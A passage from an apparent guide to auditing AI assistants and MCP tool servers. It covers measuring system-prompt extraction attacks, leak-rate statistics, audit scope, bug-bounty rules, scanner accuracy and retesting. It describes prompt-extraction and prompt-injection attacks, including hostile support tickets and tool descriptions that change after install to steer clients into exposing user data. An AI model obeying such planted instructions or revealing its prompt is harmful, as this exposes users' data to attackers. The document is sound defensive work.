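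To detect paraphrases, the tester can compare meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Texts on the same subject tend to get high similarity scores even if one contains none of the other's details. In tests by Li and colleagues, one attack on AppAgent, which operates a smartphone, produced a template full of blanks. The template contained none of the keywords from AppAgent's prompt but still scored 65% for similarity.

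Counting recovered facts takes longer but gives a clearer result. The tester lists every rule in the prompt and marks each one as recovered, missing or wrong. If the prompt has 12 rules, and the reply gets four right and invents two, recall is 4/12 = 33% and precision is 4/6 = 67%. For tool schemas, argument names and types should match exactly. The tester should leave out any schema the server already gives to every caller.

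### Longer prompts and filtered replies

Li and colleagues tested how extraction changes as prompts and applications become more complex. They gave GPT-4o 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest described a persona in about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The next levels added output formats, tools, multi-step logic and defences, and the last used real commercial prompts, some with more than 4,000 tokens.

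An existing attack did gradually worse from level to level on all five similarity measures. It also did worse when a program returned only the model's final answer, without its reasoning and tool calls, as many products do. Similarity of meaning fell the most.

These declines don't necessarily mean that long prompts are safer, because length, structure and defences changed together and the experiment can't separate their effects. The maximum percentage that a reply of a given length can reveal also falls as the prompt grows. A 300-token reply can contain all of a 100-token prompt but at most 7.5% of a 4,000-token one, though that 7.5% may include the only sentence an attacker wants.

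Li and colleagues then built a stronger attack, ExtraHerO. It starts from a blank template of a typical agent's prompt, asks about one part at a time and uses each reply to choose the next question. It stops when the replies bring little new text and restarts when the pattern of replies suggests the model is making things up. They judged the extracted prompt by its similarity to the original, by whether a model given it behaves the same way, and by whether it helps with a later attack. The table shows their main results for chatbots.

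| Measure | Best older attack | ExtraHerO |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) | 20% | 17% |
| Similarity of meaning | 63% | 75% |
| Structural keywords recovered, such as roles, tools and rules | 20% | 31% |
| Success of a later prompt injection (13% without an extracted prompt) | 71% | 77% |

ExtraHerO would look slightly worse than the older attack if measured by wording alone. On six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, it scored between 78% and 87% for meaning but recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords. Most of the older attacks recovered no keywords.

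The keyword measure is an improvement, but it counts only what the attacker recovered, so text the model invented doesn't lower the score. In one example, ExtraHerO scored 100% on a stock-control bot's prompt, even though the extracted text included instructions to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance that were not in the real prompt.

The prompt-injection result is less convincing. The injection that used an extracted prompt was worded differently from the one that didn't, so the wording may explain part of the gain in success rate. One older attack recovered only 0.3% of the keywords, yet using its output raised the injection's success rate from 13% to 41%.

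In a separate test, Li and colleagues added an instruction not to reveal the prompt. ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 50% to 15%, but its meaning score fell only from 81% to 73%. A tester who measured only meaning would have concluded that the instruction did little. GPT-4o is an old model, so current models may leak at different rates. The disagreement between the measures is still a good reason to report more than one.

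### When the tester doesn't know the prompt

An outside researcher usually has no original to compare with, so they look for agreement between separate attempts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms this way. They sent each question ten times and kept a suspected leak if at least seven replies agreed in meaning. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and both had to confirm the leak. If the team could reach the developer, they asked the developer to confirm it instead. The share of applications that leaked ranged from 81% to 94% across the platforms.

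The seven-in-ten rule filters out one-off inventions, but it also discards real leaks that happen less often. A question that draws out the prompt half the time would pass 17% of the time, and one that draws it out 30% of the time would pass about 1% of the time. The researchers tried several questions on each application, so a leak had more than one chance to pass.

Agreement between replies can also help reconstruct a prompt. *PLeak* (2024) sends several different requests and keeps the text the replies share, since invented details are less likely to recur.

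But a model can also repeat a false account of itself, as some did in the JustAsk experiments. Step3, for example, named three different developers depending on the question. Zheng and colleagues still counted its prompt as extracted, with an agreement score of 0.77. Their hardest successful extraction, from GPT-5.2-Codex, ended with the model filling in a template it had been led to treat as fictional.

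Zheng and colleagues tested their method on four models whose prompts they knew. Agreement between answers had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. This is weaker support than it seems, because the correlation rests on 12 measurements, three per model, and both scores rose as each conversation went on. The "true" prompts also contained text extracted from the models earlier, so a model that described itself as usual would have come close to the right answer.

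A developer can also cause false agreement on purpose. One defence that Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested puts a fake prompt in the context, so ten attempts to extract the prompt might all return the same fake.

Agreement between collectors of leaked prompts has similar limits as evidence. For *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 88 prompts from six public repositories. Fifty had a counterpart in another repository, and 22 of those overlapped with it by more than 70%. Lin and colleagues treat high overlap as a sign of authenticity, but one collector may have copied another. They attribute low overlap to different versions or missing tool definitions. For example, two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26% because collectors had extracted them on different dates with different tools. This is plausible, but the comparison can't expose a fake if low overlap never counts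 against a prompt.

Evidence from outside the conversation is much stronger. Yang, Zeng and colleagues found a working key for a mapping service in a travel application's prompt, and the developer revoked the key after they reported it. A tester can also check whether the application follows the extracted rules. If the text requires a manager's approval for refunds over $80, the tester could request $80 and then $81 in a test account and see whether only the second request needs approval. That would confirm one rule but not the rest of the text. An auditor working for the retailer can more easily ask the developers for the prompt.

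### How many attempts are enough?

If each attempt leaks with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one leak in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers often have to work out which leak rates could have produced a run of refusals. After *n* straight refusals, the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 20 refusals, that is about 14%. If the true rate were higher, 20 straight refusals would happen less than 5% of the time.

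| Refusals in a row | Highest leak rate still plausible | Chance of a leak in 10 attempts at that rate | Chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 40% | 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |

An assistant that refuses all 20 attempts to make it leak may still leak often enough that someone who tried ten times would probably succeed. After *n* refusals with no leaks, the highest plausible leak rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 15% for 20 refusals. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

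A single leak gives only a rough estimate of the leak rate. One leak in 20 attempts suggests a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. If the reply contained a canary, the leak is still certain.

These calculations fail if the attempts affect one another. Within one conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of its input, so it may repeat a refusal or build on something it has already revealed. Each attempt should therefore start in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off. Yang, Zeng and colleagues cleared the chat history after each session.

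Repeated attempts in a session aren't independent if a filter can block the rest of the session, as AdvGuard from Nayan and colleagues can. If a filter blocks a 20-message session after the third message, the remaining 17 refusals provide no evidence about the model. Attempts also aren't independent when replies are cached or when settings make the model give nearly the same answer every time.

Real attackers change their requests according to the replies, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. When it does, the formula understates the risk. If a tester tries 20 different probes once each, the 14% limit applies to the average leak rate of those 20 probes and doesn't cover any probe that nobody tried.

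### How garak and AgentSeal score probes

garak's score runs from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.85 means that most of the prompt's four-character sequences appear in the reply, and about 0.5 means some shared phrases among unrelated text. If the whole reply is an exact excerpt from the prompt, for example because the model reached its length limit, garak gives it 0.95 by default. This prevents a long but incomplete leak from scoring low. However, the documentation mentions no minimum length for the excerpt, so a tester should read any short reply with a high score. A stricter version of the detector flags only close copies.

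AgentSeal counts a prompt as leaked if more than 50% of its five-word sequences appear in the reply, and as partly leaked if more than 25% of its three-word sequences do. It also checks for distinctive phrases, with thresholds of 60% for a leak and 30% for a partial leak. The first refund reply in the earlier table scores exactly 50% on five-word sequences, so that check would miss it, but the three-word check would record a partial leak.

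If the tester doesn't supply the true prompt, AgentSeal checks only for refusal phrases. It could then mark a reply as blocked even if the assistant apologized for not sharing its instructions and then summarized them. AgentSeal puts canaries in the attack text to test whether the model obeys an injected command, so a canary in the reply doesn't show that the system prompt leaked.

AgentSeal combines its results into a trust score from 0 to 100, with resistance to extraction making up 40%. A blocked probe scores 100, a partial leak 35, a leak 0 and a technical error 50. If the extraction part is a plain average of its 82 probes, one probe that reveals the entire prompt lowers the total by only about half a point, and an assistant that resisted everything else would still be rated "excellent". An auditor should therefore report individual leaks and use the trust score only as a rough way to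 compare versions of the same assistant.

AgentSeal doesn't use a language model to judge replies, so the same reply always gets the same verdict. Its makers advertise fully reproducible results for this reason, but the assistant may reply differently in the next scan, which can change the results.

### What a reproducible finding records

For a server leak, the tester should save the exact request and raw reply, the time, the server and protocol versions, the identity behind the token, and the result of the control, so that another person can repeat the request with an equivalent account. The report should not contain the token itself.

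A leak through a model needs a longer record:

- the client's version, the exact model version and any settings that affect its replies
- the system prompt and tool descriptions in use, or a fingerprint of them if they are confidential
- every message in the conversation, including tool calls and their results, and whether the conversation was new
- the original replies in full, before any translation or decoding
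- the number of attempts for each probe, including refusals and technical errors, and the rule for when to stop
- where each canary was planted and where it appeared
- the scoring method, its threshold and the scores of ordinary conversations

The stopping rule matters because a tester who stops at the first leak will tend to overestimate the leak rate. The test record may contain secrets, so access to it should be limited. Yang, Zeng and colleagues kept leaked prompts on restricted servers and deleted them after notifying the developers and platforms.

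For the retailer, a finding could read: "The assistant revealed the canary from its refund rules in 3 of 40 new conversations that used the same translation request (7.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 20.4%)." If the developers repeat the test 20 times and see no leak, that doesn't contradict the finding, because at a rate of 7.5%, about one in five sets of 20 tests would show no leak.

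## What should a security audit include and leave out?

The ticketing company and the retailer could each pay for a thorough audit and still leave the route between their systems untested. To prevent this, they need an audit scope, a written statement of which components, attackers and tests an audit includes and excludes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* found disclosed flaws in servers, in clients and in the software kits they are built on, so an audit of one component can't replace audits of the others.

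Most audits examine the server alone, the client, or a deployed combination of the two. A server audit suits the ticketing company, which sells one server to many retailers. A client audit, which includes the system prompt and model, suits the retailer. An audit of a deployed combination examines a particular client connected to particular servers, with the permissions they actually have.

| | Server alone | Client, system prompt and model | Deployed combination |
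|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Tickets, attachments, saved searches, the server's credentials | System prompt, conversations, keys, the machine the client runs on | Data and actions within reach only when the parts work together |
| Assumed attacker | A stranger, another retailer with a valid key, or the author of text that a model copies into an argument | A customer in the chat, a hostile server, or the author of a ticket or web page | The author of a ticket, or one hostile server among several honest ones |
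| Entry points | Protocol messages, HTTP headers, logins, tool arguments | Chat, tool descriptions, tool results, links, configuration files | All of these, under the live settings and permissions |
| Access the tester needs | Staging copy, two customer accounts, source code, logs | Staging copy, the true system prompt, a record of the model's context and calls | Staging copies and logs from both companies, and permission from both |
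| Suitable probes | Hand-written requests, two-account canary tests, reused state handles | Conversational extraction, a test server that records arguments, hostile descriptions | Canaries followed from one system to the next, harmless instructions planted in tickets |
| Exclusions | Every client, system prompt and outside model | The server's internal code, the model's training | Full tests of each component, the model's training |
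| Who repairs findings | Ticketing company | Retailer, or the model's provider if the fault recurs in other clients | The party the two companies name in advance, usually the retailer, which chose the permissions |

The server column describes a service that many customers share. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes this from a deployment that runs entirely on one machine and from a hosted server with a single customer. An audit of a local server that communicates over stdio can drop the two-account tests and spend the time on arguments that contain hostile text. A hosted server with one customer still needs authentication tests, and may need tests of the separation between that customer's users.

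### A scope statement for the support-desk server

The ticketing company could agree on this statement with its auditor:

> The auditor will test release 5.2 of the support-desk server, which supports protocol version 2026-07-28 over HTTP, on a staging copy with the same code and access rules as the live service. The assets are tickets, attachments, saved searches, logs and the server's own credentials. The auditor will act as a stranger without a key, a retailer with a read-only key, a retailer with a full key, and a customer whose words a model has copied into a tool call. The tests cover authentication, permissions, every tool argument, state handles, error messages and the separation of one retailer's data from another's. They also cover all text that the server supplies for models: tool names and descriptions, argument schemas, server instructions, prompt templates and the text of every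 reply. They exclude every retailer's assistant, system prompt and model, the login provider's own systems, the live service and denial of service. The ticketing company will supply two invented retailers, the source code, a list of who may see which tools, and a contact who can stop the test. The auditor may change or delete only tickets created for the test. If the auditor sees a flaw outside this scope, they will stop, keep only the evidence needed to identify it, and tell the contact within one working day. The ticketing company will inform the affected party within five working days; if it does not, the auditor may do so. The results apply to the release, tool list, key permissions and protocol version that the report records.

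An auditor can test for the fourth attacker in clause 3 without running a model. The auditor writes the tool call by hand and puts the hostile text in the argument, which is the worst a model could send.

Clause 6 excludes system-prompt extraction because the server normally doesn't receive the retailer's system prompt, so a failed attempt would prove nothing about the server. The ticketing company also can't authorize anyone to probe a retailer's assistant. Clause 5 still covers the server's instructions, as well as the refund rules if the server stores them as a template. If the server calls a model of its own, the ticketing company should add that model and its prompt to the statement.

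The audit should include tool descriptions because the ticketing company writes them and every retailer's model may read them. A hidden instruction or an internal address in one description can therefore affect all the retailers. The auditor should also look for arguments that collect more data than the tool needs, such as a required field for the conversation history.

Returned text needs a little more care because some of it comes from customers. A hostile attachment isn't a finding if the server returns it accurately. The auditor can check that each reply keeps customers' text and the server's messages in separate fields, so that a client can treat them differently. A reply that contains another retailer's data or an internal file path would be a finding under clause 4.

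Commercial testers offer similar terms. In *AI & MCP Security Testing*, Appsecco, the company Mahajan founded, promises to confirm tools, data paths, connected systems and exclusions in writing before a test starts. It usually asks for a staging environment and limited credentials, and it focuses on the customer's implementation rather than the model provider.

### Passing on a finding that is out of scope

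Suppose a retailer uses the same staging copy to test its assistant. The auditor notices a call to `close_ticket` in the server's log with the reason "refund under the $80 limit, no manager needed". The server handled the call correctly, but the retailer's assistant has sent part of its system prompt to another company.

The auditor shouldn't open the retailer's assistant to see what else it reveals. Under clause 9, the auditor records the time, the tool, the argument and the reasons for suspecting the client, and states that nobody has tested the client. The auditor should leave the severity open, because the leak is a vulnerability only if the retailer's refund code doesn't enforce the limit, and the auditor can't see that code. The same log entry may still lead to a finding in scope if, for example, the ticketing company keeps such text for years without needing it.

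The last sentence of clause 9 matters because the auditor's contract is with the ticketing company and would probably forbid direct contact with a retailer. Agreeing on the route beforehand also makes it harder for either company to dismiss the report as the other's problem. Reports of flaws in an official software kit go to the Model Context Protocol project, which accepts them under its own policy.

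Large companies already divide security and AI safety reports between their own teams. OpenAI (2026) runs a separate bounty programme for each and says its staff may move a report from one to the other. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its security bounty but gives researchers a separate address for reporting them.

### Where published boundaries fall

HashiCorp's threat model for its Vault server excludes only the underlying language model and its inherent vulnerabilities. Yet HashiCorp also lists hallucination as a threat, though it can't fix that risk in the server, and tells users to check a model's output before applying any changes. Such a threat model is useful to an auditor, but it is too broad to serve as an audit scope, which must also specify what the auditor will test and who will fix any problems.

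The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance defines its exclusions by subject. It leaves out content safety, misinformation, ethics unrelated to security, performance, legal compliance and the implementation details of particular tools. It also leaves out general model safety and alignment "beyond their security implications". That qualification keeps a model that obeys instructions in a hostile ticket within scope, whereas HashiCorp's wording would arguably exclude it. The Coalition's boundary therefore suits an audit of the server and its language-model client as deployed together, while HashiCorp's suits an audit of the server alone. The Coalition wrote its guidance for the 2025 revisions of the protocol, so its advice about sessions needs updating.

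Bug-bounty rules are more specific because companies use them to decide what to pay. Under Microsoft's severity rules for AI systems, extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability", but extracting another user's confidential input is one, rated "important". Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for reports of prompt leaks but offers up to $20,000 for SQL injection, server-side request forgery or improper access control.

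Other sources don't exclude all prompt leaks. *AI / ML Security*, the rules of the Russian technology company Yandex, excludes a leaked system prompt unless it discloses significant technical secrets. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for organizations that run such programmes, gives system-prompt leaks as an example of an AI security vulnerability. The difference from Microsoft's position may be small in practice. Microsoft would probably still want to hear about a working key in a prompt, since the key would give access to something else.

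Google, Microsoft and 0DIN judge prompt injections by their effects. SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two injections that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google excludes injections that only change what the model writes. Microsoft rejects injections that affect only the attacker, and rates the theft of another user's data as critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything. Under 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the test is whether an attacker can make the application read, write or execute something without authorization. If only the model's output changes, 0DIN treats the flaw as one in the model.

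An audit scope can exclude prompt injections that change only the wording of the attacker's own replies, which removes very little from the audit. A blanket exclusion of prompt injection is riskier because it could remove the most serious finding in a client audit.

OpenAI accepts a report of a third-party injection only if the attack works at least half the time. A public programme needs some limit on what its staff have to reproduce, but an auditor shouldn't copy this threshold, because the ContextLeak attack on Claude Code would fall well short of it even though an attacker could reach thousands of users. OpenAI also requires anyone testing MCP risks to follow the terms of any third party involved, so its permission to test ChatGPT doesn't extend to someone else's server.

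Anthropic's *How we approach security* states that the company does not manage or audit any MCP servers, and encourages users of Claude Code to write their own or choose providers they trust. A retailer that connects Claude Code to a server therefore can't assume that anyone has tested the server or the connection. A lack of published flaws is no reassurance either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for flaws in AI agents and then kept quiet about them.

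### The case against separate audits

The US National Security Agency disagrees that component owners can handle these risks one at a time. Its May 2026 guidance covers agents that call new tools at runtime, trust one another's output without checking it, and share context between tasks. The NSA writes that these behaviors are not "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level". It wants organizations to treat the whole environment as a continuum, because a small mismatch at one stage can grow into an exploitable flaw at another.

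In the agency's best example, researchers connected a client to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description was harmless at installation but changed after the second use to steer the client into exposing the user's messages. Neither an audit of the WhatsApp server nor a first look at the malicious server would have found anything wrong.

The same guidance tells organizations to define trust boundaries between agents, plugins, models and users, and to give each its own assumptions and controls. That advice is hard to follow without testing the components separately. The NSA's argument is a good reason to test across the boundaries as well, but it doesn't show that component audits are useless.

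A reasonable compromise is to audit each component and then run a short end-to-end test. Four known cases give a rough idea of how well this would work. The Coalition for Secure AI describes two of them. In the first, a flaw in Asana's service let data cross between as many as 1,000 organizations in May 2025. In the second, researchers showed that hostile text in a support ticket could make a client such as Cursor expose private tables through a server for the database service Supabase. The other two are the WhatsApp attack and the theft from private GitHub repositories. The table gives the likely result of each kind of test, but nobody has tried these tests in practice.

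| Case | Server audit | Client audit | Short end-to-end test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | Finds the flaw with two accounts | Misses it | Misses it if the test uses one organization |
| Supabase | Finds that the server's database access is too broad | Finds that the client acts on hostile text | Shows the whole path |
| WhatsApp | Clears the WhatsApp server | Finds the missing check if the tester changes an approved description | Shows the theft if the test includes a second server |
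| GitHub | Clears the code | Finds that the client lets private data into public places | Shows the theft if the test token has the user's real permissions |

On this evidence, whole-system tests and component audits cannot replace each other. A whole-system test using one customer's account would have missed the flaw at Asana, which may have affected more organizations than any of the other three problems. Component audits would have found parts of those three, but each component's owner could have rated its part as minor.

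For the retailer's assistant, the end-to-end test could consist of five checks:

1. An attachment asks the assistant to close a disposable ticket. The client should refuse or ask the customer.
2. One test customer asks for another's ticket by its number. The assistant should not show it, even though both customers share the retailer's key.
3. A script takes the model's place and copies a canary from a ticket into a call to the parcel-tracking server. The client should block the call.
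4. A test server changes a description that the retailer has approved. The client should withhold the tool.
5. The tester traces one of these requests through both companies' logs. The entries should match.

The script in the third check always writes the call an attacker would want. If the client blocks that call, the control works however the model behaves, and the tester doesn't need hundreds of conversations to show it. Where no such control exists, the tester has to run those conversations with the real model and count how often the attack succeeds.

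This test is short only for small systems, because data can pass between *n* servers in *n*(*n* − 1) directions. The retailer's two servers give two directions, while a client with ten servers has 90. The tester of a larger system has to choose which directions to test, and should probably start with those from a server that holds private data to one that can send data outside.

### What automated scanners find

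Scanners are meant to do much of this work in minutes, but their alerts need manual review. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) examined 33 local servers with 433 tools in April. A Cisco scanner that searched tool descriptions for suspicious patterns raised 27 alerts on ten servers. Cankurt reviewed them all and judged 6 to be genuine concerns. Another 8 flagged ordinary instructions such as "You MUST call this function first", 10 flagged functions that the tool openly offers, such as taking screenshots, and 3 were plain errors. One browser tool triggered an alert for script injection because its description stated that it removes scripts.

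Cankurt counted 78% of the alerts as false. The figure is somewhat uncertain because one alert about a Postgres tool is listed as both a false positive and a genuine concern. Counting it as false gives 81%. Some of the "genuine" concerns are also matters of opinion. One is that a file-search tool could find stored credentials, which is true of any such tool.

Cankurt also ran two other scanners on different kinds of evidence. Mcp-scan reported 33 changes in tool definitions, most of them harmless. Mcp-audit checked ten remote servers and reported seven for missing authentication. Four of those seven were open to anyone, and the other three required a login that their configuration didn't mention. Mcp-audit also flagged an official MCP server as a probable imitation.

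None of this shows how many vulnerabilities the scanners missed. The best comparison of missed vulnerabilities comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested their tool VIPER-MCP and two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had cleared.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Cleared servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 (92%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner, which probes a running server | 47 (36%) | 56 (43%) |
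| Cisco's scanner, with a language model as judge | 35 (27%) | 32 (25%) |

Cisco's scanner flagged vulnerable and cleared servers at almost the same rate, so its alerts were nearly useless for telling them apart. MCPSafetyScanner flagged the cleared servers more often than the vulnerable ones. Both tools often treated a powerful function as a dangerous one.

The comparison with Cisco's scanner favours VIPER-MCP, though. All the flaws were in how server code handles arguments, and Cisco's scanner can't detect these because it reads descriptions. VIPER-MCP had also discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. If its ten misses were all among the other 63, it missed about 16% of the flaws that other people had found, twice the reported rate of 7.7%. It doesn't check for SQL injection or missing authentication, so much of a server audit remains after a clean result.

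How a scanner works seems to matter more than which product it is. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official MCP registry, searched the code of 14,353 servers with pattern rules and checked 294 of the alerts by hand. Of those, 56% were correct, including 93% of the alerts about dependencies without a fixed version but only 17% of the alerts about command injection. Pattern rules can detect a missing version number but can't easily determine whether an argument ever reaches a command shell.

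Kraishan used these figures to correct the raw counts. The scanner reported command injection in 1.06% of servers, and multiplying by 7/42 reduces that to 0.18%. One person labelled all the alerts, and only 42 of each type, so the corrected figures are approximate. The scanner found no tool poisoning, which suggests that obvious cases are rare in the registry, but it may have missed disguised ones.

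A detector that follows arguments through the code did much better. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* checked 41 servers that such a detector had flagged and found four false alarms, so about 90% of the flags were correct. Padilla's tests of live servers produced some of the largest published counts, but Padilla has not yet reported how often those tests are right.

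Deliberately malicious servers are a separate problem. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of 12 attack types, and both had limited success. The better one, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, used the language model GPT-4o, took about ten minutes per server and cost about $0.50 each time. A current model might do better.

An auditor can use scanners to decide where to look, as long as a person confirms each alert before it becomes a finding. Anthropic's bounty rules already require this and allow staff to close unvalidated scanner reports. Kraishan suggests letting the accurate checks block a software release automatically and sending the inaccurate ones through closer code analysis first. Scanning is also the practical way to find servers that nobody listed in the scope. The NSA recommends that organizations regularly scan their own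 networks for servers without a login or approval.

The scope statement should name the scanner, its version and any model it uses. When Sun and colleagues tried five models in VIPER-MCP's different roles, the best combination triggered flaws in 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Combinations that relied on Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the attacks triggered almost none, because the model refused. Without that information, a reader could mistake a model's refusals for evidence that the server is secure.

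### Which changes require a new test?

An audit describes a system on a particular date, and tool servers change quickly. Kraishan compared the registry entries of 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. About half had changed their description, packages or address, and 41% had done so while their identifiers stayed the same. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Many of these changes were probably small edits to a description, but an annual audit would still be out of date for most of the year.

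The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool has changed. Among the silent changes, 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. Most were surely routine moves, as Kraishan says, but a client can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

OpenAI partly addresses this problem by reviewing tools before it publishes them in ChatGPT. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, asked why a small change to one description hadn't appeared and was told that ChatGPT uses a snapshot that OpenAI has reviewed. Any change to a tool's name, description or schema, or to the tool list, needs a new scan and review. OpenAI's submission guide also tells developers to scan their tools again after correcting the labels that describe what a tool does.

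The snapshot blocks rug pulls that change a tool's description, but the developer can still change the code behind a reviewed description at any time. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explains that the tool list is locked at submission, while calls still go to the developer's live server.

Most changes don't call for a full audit. The table lists the tests to repeat for the support desk.

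| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A tool's description or schema, or the server's instructions | Review of the new text, probes of any new argument, and a check that the client withholds the tool until someone approves it |
| A tool's code, with the same description | All server probes for that tool |
| Permissions of a key, role or token | Comparison of tool lists, the two-account test and the end-to-end test |
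| Protocol version | Authentication on every request, state handles, caching and error codes on the server, and approval screens in the client |
| Model or its settings | System-prompt probes, hostile descriptions and attachments, and calls to the test server |
| System prompt | A search for secrets and access rules, then the extraction probes |
| An additional server | Duplicate tool names and the flow of data to and from the new server |
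| The server's address or owner | Confirmation of who runs it, then the server audit |

Changing the model doesn't affect an audit of the server alone, unless the server runs that model itself, but it can invalidate most of the results for the client. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone may replace a model with a weaker one without the same safeguards, and in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests the success of tool poisoning depended heavily on the model. A newer model also needs testing, because it may fill in arguments that the old one left empty.

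A server that relied on the old handshake to check its callers could pass an audit under the earlier protocol version and fail under the July 2026 revision, even if its tools and data stayed the same.

Permission changes are the easiest to overlook, because an administrator can widen a token's access without touching any code. The NSA notes that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval. In the GitHub case, whether the deployment was safe or leaked data depended on which repositories one token covered.

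To help the retailer notice these changes, the auditor can record the release number, each key's permissions, the protocol version, the exact model and a fingerprint of the tool list at the end of the test. The retailer can then automatically compare the tool list, its keys and its own settings with this record every day. It can't see changes to the ticketing company's code, so its contract should require the company to announce new releases and say which tools they affect.
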